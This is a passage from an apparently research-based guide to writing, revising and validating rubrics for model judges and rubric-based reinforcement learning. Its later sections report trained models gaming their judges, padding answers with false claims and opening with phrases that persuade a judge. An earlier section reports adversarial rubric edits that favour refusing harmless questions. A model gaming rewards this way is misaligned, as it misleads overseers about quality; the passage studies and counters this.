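Checks like these can catch serious failures that a general rating misses. In one of Song and colleagues' creative tasks, a model wrote an outline instead of the story it was asked for. One judge noticed and gave it 3.0, while another gave it 9.7 and praised its themes. A yes/no criterion asking whether the response is a finished story would probably have resolved the disagreement.

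But a joke can pass every check in the table and still not be funny. The judge in HumorGen tagged 96% of winning jokes as having a well-placed punchline and 72% as concise. The tags describe the judge's reasons for its own choices, which hardly matched the students'. If a developer turned these tags into criteria, the rubric would reproduce the judge's taste in more detail.

A criterion can be more specific without being easier to verify. For a Gothic horror story, the judges in Song and colleagues' study replaced "style" and "suspense" with criteria such as "The Uncanny Familiar". This wording is more specific to the genre, but two readers could still disagree about whether a story has that quality, or whether it should.

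#### Naming the audience

Some disagreement about taste comes from differences between audiences. A joke about mortgage rates may amuse homeowners and baffle ten-year-olds, so a judge given the criterion "is funny" has to guess the audience. A criterion for a wedding toast could instead be that guests who have never met the couple would understand the jokes. Specifying the audience should matter most for humour, since people in the Oogiri study found a joke funnier when they could relate to it.

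But a judge may not use this information. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, adding one sentence of context changed people's ratings but not the models'. Each sentence described the product rather than the person judging it, so the result may not apply to a named audience. A developer can test this by scoring the same response with different audiences in the criterion. If the mortgage joke gets the same score for homeowners and for ten-year-olds, the judge is ignoring the audience.

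#### Keeping several people's views

People within one audience may still disagree about a joke, and an average rating hides this, as it does with CoVal's ratings of criteria. A comedian might prefer a joke that half the audience loves and half hates to one that everyone finds mediocre, and someone writing a company newsletter would probably prefer neither. Reporting the share of people who liked each response distinguishes the divisive joke from the mediocre one.

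Small samples are unreliable for measuring taste. If a large audience is evenly split between two jokes, a sample of ten people will favour one of them by at least seven to three about a third of the time. With 100 people, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. A panel of models is a poor substitute for people because the models make many of the same errors.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that models should be dependable where professionals agree and adjustable where their tastes differ. The same division works for judging. If a response is for one person, a judge can remove the candidates that fail the checks and let that person choose among the rest.

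## Revising criteria with human evaluators

A person has to accept the criteria before a judge can use them to rule out responses on that person's behalf. A model's first draft is rarely good enough, since even the best method tested on RubricBench missed almost half of the criteria people had written. People can correct the draft, but they often don't know what they want until they have read some outputs, and an edit that looks sensible can make the judge less accurate.

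### Choosing checks by grading outputs

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, present EvalGen, a tool for developers who want to test the outputs of a prompt. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests yes/no criteria. The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria, and decides whether a program or a model judge should test each one.
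2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check is a short Python function or a judge prompt that passes or fails an output.
3. The tool runs every candidate on all the outputs. In the meantime, the developer marks a sample of outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the candidate that best fits these grades, provided that it doesn't fail too many good outputs.
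5. A report shows how well the checks match the grades, and the developer can change the criteria and start again.

Developers can also choose to grade at least five outputs before they see any suggested criteria.

The measure of fit combines coverage, which is the share of bad outputs that a check fails, and the false failure rate, which is the share of good outputs that it fails.

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) ÷ (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

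Suppose a developer marks six wedding toasts as good and four as bad. A candidate check for length fails three of the bad toasts and one of the good ones, so its coverage is 75%, its false failure rate is 17% and its alignment is 0.79. A check that fails every toast has full coverage but an alignment of 0.

A single grade per output saves time, but a bad grade is harder to interpret than a good one. A good toast should pass every criterion, so a check that fails it is probably wrong. A bad toast may have only one fault, such as leaving out the bride's father. If its length is right, the length check should pass it, but that lowers the check's coverage. Several people who tried EvalGen asked to grade each criterion separately, partly because they found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind at once.

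Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes and selects checks without asking anyone about the criteria. The two tasks were extracting information from doctor-patient calls without identifying the patient and writing descriptions of Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output.

| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE |
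|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades supplied | 16 | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Checks kept | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

EvalGen did as well as SPADE or better, with fewer checks and far fewer grades. One of SPADE's checks on the product descriptions was a program that searched for phrases such as "never order", whereas EvalGen used a judge to assess whether the whole description was positive. However, the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves and graded the outputs, which made its checks more likely to match the grades. Neither set of checks was reliable enough to use unsupervised. On the medical task, two-thirds of the bad outputs passed, and on the product task, 39% of the good ones failed.

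### Criteria drift

Nine practitioners then tried EvalGen on a prompt that extracts well-known people and organizations from tweets. Eight were pleased with how well the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, though participants typically deleted some and added one or two of their own. They were less sure that the final checks matched their grades. On a scale from 1 to 7, four rated the match above the midpoint, four below it, and one at the midpoint.

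The ratings were low mainly because participants were still working out their criteria as they graded. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading leads them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two participants first failed any output in which an extracted name wasn't a proper noun. After reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns.

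Two participants agreed on the wording of a criterion about hashtags but meant different things by it. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike in the output at all, while the other wanted the name without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so matched only the second participant's grades. More grades wouldn't have helped the first participant, because every candidate check relied on the same reading of the criterion. That participant could state the requirement precisely only after grading several outputs.

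Drift also makes old grades unreliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. A tool that learns from such grades will select checks that fit a standard the person no longer holds, so people should review their earlier grades whenever they change a criterion.

In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) found the same difficulty among eight practitioners choosing a model to write news headlines. Their tool asked for criteria before it showed any headlines, and one participant struggled to write them without examples. Participants also tended to start with accuracy and consider style only later.

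If a team fixes its criteria before anyone reads outputs, the criteria will miss some of what evaluators value. For example, a family that asks a model for a wedding toast may not think to rule out jokes about the bride's former boyfriends until they read one.

Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. Participants who came to accept outputs in which most names are proper nouns may have become more realistic, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. If a developer keeps the old wording and records the reason for each change, someone who hasn't read the outputs can decide which explanation is more likely. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs keep raising questions. Their participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes, which is too short to show whether drift slows down.

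### Experts, lay users and models

If reading outputs both reveals requirements and lowers standards, it matters who reads them and when. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) collected criteria from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay users who had received help from such professionals, and five models. Each person wrote criteria for three prompts in one field, while each model covered both fields. They all then read three responses to each prompt and revised or added criteria. The table paraphrases some of the results.

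| Prompt | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a breakfast cereal | Less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, at least 10% for fibre | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assesses the possible impact of added sugar |
| Advise on weight loss | Doesn't include specific diets, such as ketogenic ones | Gives examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |
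| Explain quadratic equations | Includes the standard form, ax² + bx + c | Starts with a short introduction to ease the reader in | States the quadratic formula correctly |

Experts supplied facts and thresholds that weren't in the prompt. Lay users cared more about whether they could understand and use the answer, and the models mostly restated the request in general terms.

People used the outputs to find faults. When a response recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion against both. The models added no criteria about missing or incorrect content, and tended to turn whatever a response contained into a requirement. This sometimes contradicted the experts. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, but a model added a criterion requiring a breakdown of the next steps. A dietitian wanted responses to avoid the term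 "glycemic index", but a model's criterion required them to explain it.

Seeing outputs changed which criteria the experts wrote. Before they saw any, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether a response was easy to understand, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 each before seeing outputs to 0.6 after. If the dietitians had read outputs first, they might have thought less about what a good dietitian would ask.

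Szymanski and colleagues therefore propose dividing the work:

| Who | When | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Before seeing outputs, and again afterwards if there is enough money | Professional requirements first, then errors and omissions in the outputs |
| Lay users | After seeing outputs, as part of usability testing | Clarity, format and tone |
| Models | Before seeing outputs | Basic checks that a response covers the prompt, and help with rewording vague criteria |

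Writing some criteria before reading outputs gives experts a standard that the outputs haven't influenced. This is compatible with EvalGen's lesson, because they can still revise their criteria afterward.

Nobody has yet tested this division of labour. Szymanski and colleagues didn't measure whether criteria from any of the groups made a judge more accurate. The models wrote their criteria in August 2024 from a deliberately simple prompt, so newer models with better prompts may write more specific ones.

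#### Giving experts a way to test their edits

Experts also need to see what their changes do. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a team building a chatbot to advise university teachers. The developers drafted a rubric from general advice on good practice, then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the judge's scores for some responses with their own opinions, and tried the chatbot.

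The experts found cases where they disagreed with the judge, and tried to resolve the disagreements by clarifying the wording and the score levels. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the workshop to see whether a change had worked, so they made only minor edits. The team later asked experts to score whole conversations against the criteria, but this was so tedious that the developers took over. A workshop would probably achieve more if the developers prepared a few short examples and rescored them after each edit.

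### Selecting criteria from several drafts

Experts can also describe the mistakes they expect and leave the drafting to models. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, used this approach for 223 professional tasks that test whether a model recognizes what kind of problem it is facing. For each task, the work had three stages:

1. Practitioners explain how they would approach the situation, which insight matters most and which mistakes they expect. The project records these as structured notes.
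2. At least three models from different companies each use the notes to write 15 criteria: five mandatory, five that indicate a thorough answer and five that indicate an excellent one.
3. Maloo picks the strongest criteria, resolves conflicts and compares the result with the notes. If a response that makes the predicted mistakes would pass all the mandatory criteria, the rubric is too easy.

In one task, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who has driven colleagues away and once sued a former employer. A conventional plan might require him to take part in code reviews, but if he later sued, he could argue that his colleagues had refused to cooperate. One mandatory criterion therefore requires goals he can meet alone, and another rules out feedback from his peers.

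A response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25e, where g and e are the shares of the thoroughness and excellence criteria that it meets. Responses that scored zero still met roughly half of the other criteria, so a rubric without the mandatory criteria would have given them substantial credit for polished work that addressed the wrong problem.

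Using several models makes the rubric less likely to share one model's blind spot, but all the models can miss the same requirement. The practitioners' notes are meant to supply such requirements. The acceptance test can show that a rubric rejects the expected mistakes, but not that it accepts good responses that take an unexpected approach. In addition, a single person made the final choice of criteria. A second reviewer could write a few good but unconventional responses and check that they pass.

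### How revision goes wrong

#### Expanding the wording

Developers may ask a model to add detail to short criteria, hoping to make them clearer to the judge. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on research reports from three commercial systems. People had written all 2,593 criteria, and the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those of nine annotators. One version of the criteria had no examples, one had a few short examples in brackets, and one had been rewritten by a model to add qualifiers and examples to each criterion.

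The table shows the macro F1 score for yes/no verdicts. The F1 score for "yes" combines the share of a judge's "yes" verdicts that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that the judge finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Reports from | Without examples | With short examples | Expanded by a model |
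|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Gemini | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Short examples raised the judge's score slightly, while expanding the criteria lowered it by about 0.2. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if half the criteria were met, so expanding the criteria made the judge much less useful, removing most of its advantage over guessing.

Sharma and colleagues think the added text changed what the criteria meant and which parts seemed important. Suppose a model expands "mentions her late father" into "honours her late father with a specific, moving memory". A toast that says only that he would have been proud meets the original criterion but fails the expanded one. The new criterion may be better, but it no longer measures what the annotators assessed.

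#### Clarifying criteria without asking people

When several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, an October study, tested whether a model could find and fix such criteria without any human labels:

1. A model splits each rubric into narrower criteria. For HealthBench, the researchers used the 34 existing ones.
2. Five judges from three companies apply the criteria to a fifth of the data, and a program ranks the criteria by how often the judges disagree.
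3. A model rewrites the most contested criteria, up to five for each quality being judged and never more than half of them. Where possible, it adds examples that all the judges passed or failed.

As a control, the same model edited an equal number of the remaining criteria, chosen at random. The judges then scored the other four-fifths of the data. The table shows how these scores differ from those under the original rubric.

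| Material | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | −0.007 (Kendall correlation) |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | −0.012 | −0.023 (macro F1) |
| Dialogue (USR) | +0.027 | +0.005 (Spearman correlation) |

For news summaries, the targeted edits raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, the only increase that met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. Editing randomly chosen criteria left alpha almost unchanged. The contested criteria were the ones that judges read differently, but editing them didn't bring the judges closer to the experts. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after the targeted edits than after the random ones, although each difference could be due to chance.

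This probably happened because the model resolved each ambiguity without knowing what the human raters had meant. For example, judges might disagree about whether "Dad would have loved this" counts as mentioning the bride's late father. A model can rewrite the criterion so that all judges agree on either answer, but only the family can say which answer is right. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between judges to find ambiguous criteria, then resolving the ambiguity with the original instructions to raters or a small set of human labels.

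The evidence is strongest for the news summaries, though even there the uncertainty does not rule out an improvement of about 0.02 in the correlation with experts. On HealthBench, the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the test items, so even a useful edit would have had little effect on the overall figures.

Han and Kim also had a model rewrite the complete rubrics once, without giving it information about disagreements. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset, while the losses in *ResearchRubrics* were much larger. The difference may be because Han and Kim's prompt told the model not to introduce new requirements. Rewording a criterion seems fairly safe, and much safer than adding content to it.

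Negative wording caused a different kind of error. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed because it asked questions, then marked the criterion as met. A developer can avoid this confusion by rewording the criterion as "requests more information" and giving it a negative weight.

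#### Checking edits on the wrong data

Comparing the judge with human labels may not be enough if the labels come from a different kind of task. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) reports that rubric edits can pass standard validation and still cut accuracy by up to 27.9 percentage points on a target domain, the material the team will use the rubric on. In the worst case in the study's preprint, *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark and the target were two collections of human judgments about harmful responses. After the edits, the judge's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target. For judgments of which response was more helpful, the largest loss was 9.5 points.

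The researchers searched for edits with this effect, so the figures show how much damage a benchmark can fail to detect, not how much ordinary editing does. When they revised the rubric only to improve its benchmark accuracy, accuracy on four target domains changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. A 4.7-point loss could still cancel out the benefit of a revision without showing up on the benchmark.

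Reading the edited rubrics wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In blind comparisons, both people and models tended to prefer them to the originals. One edited rubric treated not engaging with a request as the safest response, which sounds prudent but rewards a model for refusing harmless questions.

Adding a second benchmark helped in three of the four cases. It reduced one loss from 9.5 points to 4.3 but left the 27.9-point loss unchanged. A majority vote of three judges reduced that loss only to 25.7 points, because all three followed the same rubric.

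### Testing each edit

A team can catch these failures with a held-out set of human judgments from the target domain, which it scores before and after each edit:

1. **Collect responses from actual use.** A company that generates wedding toasts should use its customers' prompts and its own models' toasts. The sample should include important but rare cases, such as requests that the model ought to refuse.
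2. **Have people choose the better response in each pair,** without seeing the rubric, the judge's scores or the names of the models. Two people should judge some of the same pairs, to show how far people agree.
3. **Divide the pairs by prompt.** Editors can read one part, the working set, to find mistakes and try out changes. They shouldn't see the other part, the held-out set. All responses to one prompt belong in the same part.
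4. **Score the held-out set twice with the current rubric.** If the judge changes its mind on 3% of pairs with no edit at all, a change of that size means little.
5. **Make one edit and score the held-out set again,** with the same judge and settings. Count the pairs that the edit fixed and the pairs that it broke.
6. **Keep the edit only if it fixes clearly more pairs than it breaks** and doesn't harm an important group of cases. If the result is unclear, the simpler version is the better choice.

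People's preferences between whole responses are a better test of revised criteria than their verdicts on single criteria. If an edit changes what a criterion requires, the old verdicts no longer apply, but the preferences usually still do. Verdicts on single criteria are still useful in the working set, where they show which criterion caused a mistake.

The counts in step 5 are more informative than the change in accuracy. Suppose a judge is right on 150 of 200 pairs before an edit and 158 afterwards. The edit might have fixed 10 pairs and broken 2, or fixed 14 and broken 6. If we treat each changed pair as a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen by chance about once in 26 tries, and one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 about once in 9.

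Detecting smaller losses requires a larger held-out set. A loss of 28 points would be obvious with 50 pairs, but a loss of 5 points is harder to see. If an edit to a rubric changes 15% of the verdicts on 200 pairs, a 5-point loss means that the edit corrected 10 verdicts and made 20 wrong. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, or about one time in 70 with 400 pairs and the same proportions. AutoMetrics needed only about 80 ratings to choose and weight its criteria, but a held-out set of that size would miss most small losses.

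A held-out set becomes less reliable as a team repeatedly tests edits on it. If the team tries 20 useless edits and accepts any whose result would occur by chance one time in 20, it will accept one on average. Testing edits on the working set first reduces this risk. Collecting new judgments before the rubric goes into use gives a result that earlier choices couldn't have influenced. The team also needs new judgments when it changes the model that writes the responses, or when criteria drift would lead its evaluators to choose differently.

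## Using generated criteria to detect decline and to train models

Testing a rubric against held-out human choices shows whether it helps a judge choose between a team's current responses. Teams also apply rubrics to future responses. A company might score its chatbot every week to see whether an update has made it worse, or use the scores as rewards to train the next version. A rubric can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

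### Editing responses to compare two rubrics

Two rubrics can rank a set of responses in almost the same order while rewarding different things, because a better model tends to meet more criteria of every kind. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, published in October 2026, describes a more direct test of whether two rubrics measure the same things. A model edits a response as little as possible until it passes every criterion in one rubric, or fails every one. A judge then scores the edited response with the other rubric. If the rubrics measure the same things, edits that raise or lower the score on one should do the same on the other.

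When the edit makes the response pass the generated rubric, the result is

gain = (expert criteria passed after − expert criteria passed before) ÷ (expert criteria failed before)

When the edit makes the response fail the generated rubric, it is

loss = (expert criteria passed before − expert criteria passed after) ÷ (expert criteria passed before)

The gain is negative if the edit breaks more expert criteria than it fixes.

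Suppose the bride's sibling gives a new wedding toast that mentions her late father and lasts two minutes, but asks the shy bride to stand up and speak. The human and generated rubrics are the same as in the earlier comparison of toasts.

| Criterion | Original toast | Edited to pass the generated rubric | Edited to fail the generated rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generated rubric* | | | |
| Mentions her late father | Yes | Yes | No |
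| Lasts about two minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is heartfelt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opens with a childhood story | No | Yes | No |
| Ends with guests raising their glasses | No | Yes | No |
| *Human rubric* | | | |
| Speaks as the bride's sibling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions her late father | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lasts about two minutes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does not put a shy bride on the spot | No | No | No |

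A version of the toast that passes the generated rubric adds a story and a toast with glasses, but the bride still has to speak, so the gain is (3 − 3) ÷ 1 = 0. A version that fails it no longer meets two of the three human criteria that the original met, so the loss is (3 − 1) ÷ 3 = 67%. The two rubrics share the obvious requirements, which the original toast already meets, and differ on the one it misses.

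#### The HealthBench study

The researchers used 105 HealthBench prompts, 15 from each of the benchmark's seven themes. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote and edited the responses. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 wrote rubrics from the prompts alone. The study also reversed the test by editing responses to pass or fail the physicians' rubrics and scoring them with the generated ones. Each of the four combinations represents a different use.

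| Edit | Scored with | Use that it represents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | Expert rubric | Trusting a warning when the generated score falls | 55–70% of passed criteria lost |
| Fail the expert rubric | Generated rubric | Noticing that responses have become worse | 40–65% of passed criteria lost |
| Pass the generated rubric | Expert rubric | Training a model on generated criteria | Significant gain only with Opus-5's rubrics: 11% of failed criteria |
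| Pass the expert rubric | Generated rubric | Noticing that responses have improved | Significant gain only with Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

A company could therefore use these rubrics to detect a decline, but a higher score would be weak evidence of improvement. DeepSeek's rubrics were about ten points better than the others at detecting a decline, but only Opus-5's worked as a target for improvement.

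Editing responses to fail the whole generated rubric cut them to 42% of their original length on average, and losing that much text would make them fail many expert criteria even if the generated rubric were poor. Edits that target a single criterion are a fairer test, since responses edited to fail one kept 92% of their length. When the model edited a response to fail one generated criterion it had passed, no expert criterion changed from pass to fail in 47–57% of cases. When the model edited a response to pass one it had failed, no expert criterion changed from fail to pass in 82–87% of cases. Breaking a generated criterion therefore still affected expert criteria more often than fixing one did, although a failed generated criterion is a weaker sign of decline when the edit is small.

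Ordinary comparisons of the rubrics did not show this difference. The generators scored between 0.3 and 0.75 on four existing measures. Two showed no clear difference between any of the generators, and the other two showed only that Qwen3.8-27B did worse than one or both of the others. The low matching score mentioned earlier, about 0.1 instead of 0.5, came from a prompt that counted two criteria as a match only if one logically implied the other.

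Similarity between generated and expert criteria helps explain the asymmetry. On a scale from 0 to 9, generated criteria that the original responses passed averaged about 4.5 in similarity to the closest expert criterion, compared with 3.5 for those they failed.

The study covers only medicine. Its main results come from one response model, though the same asymmetry appeared with all the others except Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The study also doesn't use the criteria's weights, so losing an essential warning about a drug counts the same as losing a minor detail.

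### Training on generated criteria

Several teams have reported large gains from training models to pass generated rubrics. This is surprising if passing such a rubric hardly improves a response.

They use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In a common version, each response's reward depends on how it compares with the others:

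advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four toasts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the best has an advantage of 1.41, the worst −1.41 and the other two 0. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A rubric for training therefore has to distinguish between responses from the same model, which may be very similar.

#### Rubrics as Rewards

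Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt with a reference answer in view, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers tried two rewards:

- **Explicit:** the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and a program divides the weight of the criteria passed by the total weight. The weights are 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for an avoided pitfall.
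- **Implicit:** the judge reads all the criteria and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10.

With one criterion of each kind, a response that fails only the important criterion gets an explicit reward of 2.2 ÷ 2.9 = 0.76. The implicit reward gave the best results overall, perhaps because fixed weights don't suit every prompt.

The baseline was a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, the best version scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards*, a summary of the work, gives the scores for 1,000 HealthBench prompts as 24.9% for the baseline and 31.9% with rubrics, a gain of seven percentage points.

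Another experiment compared rewards on prompts for which physicians had already written rubrics.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics generated with a reference answer trained the model about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics generated without one were much better than no rubric, but no better than having the judge compare each response directly with the reference answer. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

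#### Checklists instead of a reward model

In *Checklists are better than reward models for aligning language models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to training models to follow instructions. As *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* describes it, a model generates a checklist of requirements for each instruction, and the response's checklist score is the reward. They report gains on standard benchmarks over a reward model, which uses no explicit criteria.

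#### RubricHub

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, produced rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Their method tries to keep the criteria difficult enough to separate good responses:

1. Several models each write criteria for a prompt, using a reference response and a list of principles for good rubrics.
2. A model merges the drafts, removing repetition and resolving conflicts.
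3. It then compares two of the best responses and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. "Is the code correct?" might become a check that the code also handles unusual inputs efficiently.

The reward is again the total weight of the criteria that the response passes, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Before using this reward, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the responses that scored highest under the rubrics.

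Qwen3-14B scored 22.8 on HealthBench before any of this training and 69.3 afterwards, above GPT-5's 67.2. The starting model had not learned to follow instructions, so any competent training would probably have produced much of the increase. The official version of the model, which had already learned to follow instructions, scored 46.7 and is a fairer baseline.

The fairest comparison used the same medical questions, from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and changed only the rubrics. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench when trained with the original rubrics and 62.1 when trained with newly generated ones.

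### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The training studies and the editing study start from different models. Qwen2.5-7B misses many basic points that any reasonable medical rubric would contain, and training on generated criteria can teach it to include them. GPT-5.6-Terra already covers most of those points, so the requirements it still misses are ones that other models are less likely to include in generated criteria. This difference can't fully explain the asymmetry, because the asymmetry also appeared with most of the other response models.

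The rubrics also differ, because the editing study used criteria written from the prompt alone, while *Rubrics as Rewards* and *RubricHub* mostly relied on reference responses. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment, removing the reference answer reduced the gain over the rubric-free rating from 12 points to 8.

Training may also teach habits that editing can't, because an edit adds only what one rubric requires. A model trained on thousands of medical rubrics might learn to ask about a patient's other medicines, which would help with prompts whose rubrics don't mention them.

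The scales of the results also exaggerate the contrast. In the editing study, GPT-5's responses passed 67% of the expert criteria. If GPT-5.6-Terra's responses passed about the same share, gaining 11% of the remaining 33% would add less than four percentage points to the total.

The results are compatible, since generated criteria can improve a weak model's average score even if meeting one generated rubric adds little to a response that is already good. But nearly all the medical evidence comes from HealthBench scores, which can rise without the model's answers getting better.

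### Meeting the criteria without improving

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical and science rubrics from RubricHub. They looked for rewards that came from the judge's mistakes, and for rewards the judge gave correctly even though the response had become worse.

#### Exploiting the judge

To find the judge's mistakes, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same criteria to the same responses. At regular intervals, they measured

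exploitation rate = (weight of newly passed criteria that all three models reject) ÷ (weight of all newly passed criteria)

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. By the end, most of what the model had newly learned to "pass" was wrong according to all three stronger judges. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%.

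The two training judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. The examples here are for the wedding toast.

| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36% | The toast should recall the father and end happily, but it only recalls him |
| Inferring something the response doesn't state | 35% | The judge assumes the speaker is the bride's sibling because the toast mentions her childhood |
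| Accepting something related | 29% | The toast mentions "absent friends" instead of her father |

Splitting compound criteria should prevent many mistakes of the first kind. A better judge reduces all three kinds, but it costs more to run on every training response.

*Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini as its judge both in training and on HealthBench, so some of its gain may come from responses that benefited from this judge's mistakes. The baseline used the same judge, but its rating did not include a list of separate claims that the model could exploit.

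A developer can watch for this problem without paying for a panel of stronger judges. The researchers put the rubric in the prompt of the model being trained, sampled responses, and calculated how likely the model would be to write them without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt and rubric)]

The gap is the average difference per token. It is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four training runs, its correlation with the stronger judges' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weaker judge, the gap peaked in the middle of training, while that judge's scores kept rising until the end. A developer could stop training when the gap stops closing.

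#### Exploiting the rubric

Correct judging isn't enough if the rubric leaves out something important. After a model was trained on medical prompts with the stronger judge, three leading models compared its responses from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

They also rated five qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

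| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the criteria encouraged this. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults or getting facts right. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria that it met fell slightly, from 52% to 50%.

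Listing the facts a medical answer should contain is easier than listing every false or distracting thing it might add. HealthBench's physician-written criteria have a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of their weight on including content. A higher HealthBench score can therefore come partly from saying more, so RubricHub's result above GPT-5 is hard to interpret.

No people compared the responses, so the preference for the original model could be an error that three model judges share. However, the usual bias of model judges towards longer answers doesn't explain it, because these judges preferred the shorter ones. The researchers didn't train on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the pitfall criteria from their generated rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score. Adding more generated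 penalties may not help unless they describe mistakes the model actually makes.

### Adding criteria during training

Watching the model as it trains can reveal such mistakes, including ones that people would be unlikely to forbid in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives the example of a model that learns to open with a sentence such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which can persuade a judge that the advice is relevant.

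The method repeats these steps throughout training:

1. The current model and an earlier version of it each write eight responses to a prompt.
2. Another model compares the responses in pairs and looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into new criteria with weights, then merges those that overlap. About eight remain.
4. The judge scores the responses with the old and new criteria together, and the trained model learns from these scores.

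The original rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide might only require the answer to mention that limewater turns milky. Two responses could both meet it even if one adds an irrelevant detail about acids. Comparing them could lead to a criterion against such padding. One of the new criteria in the study was that the response "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration".

The researchers also give a mathematical reason for filling gaps in a rubric. If an ideal reward were a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, then

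error in the direction of training ≤ G × (total weight of the missing criteria)

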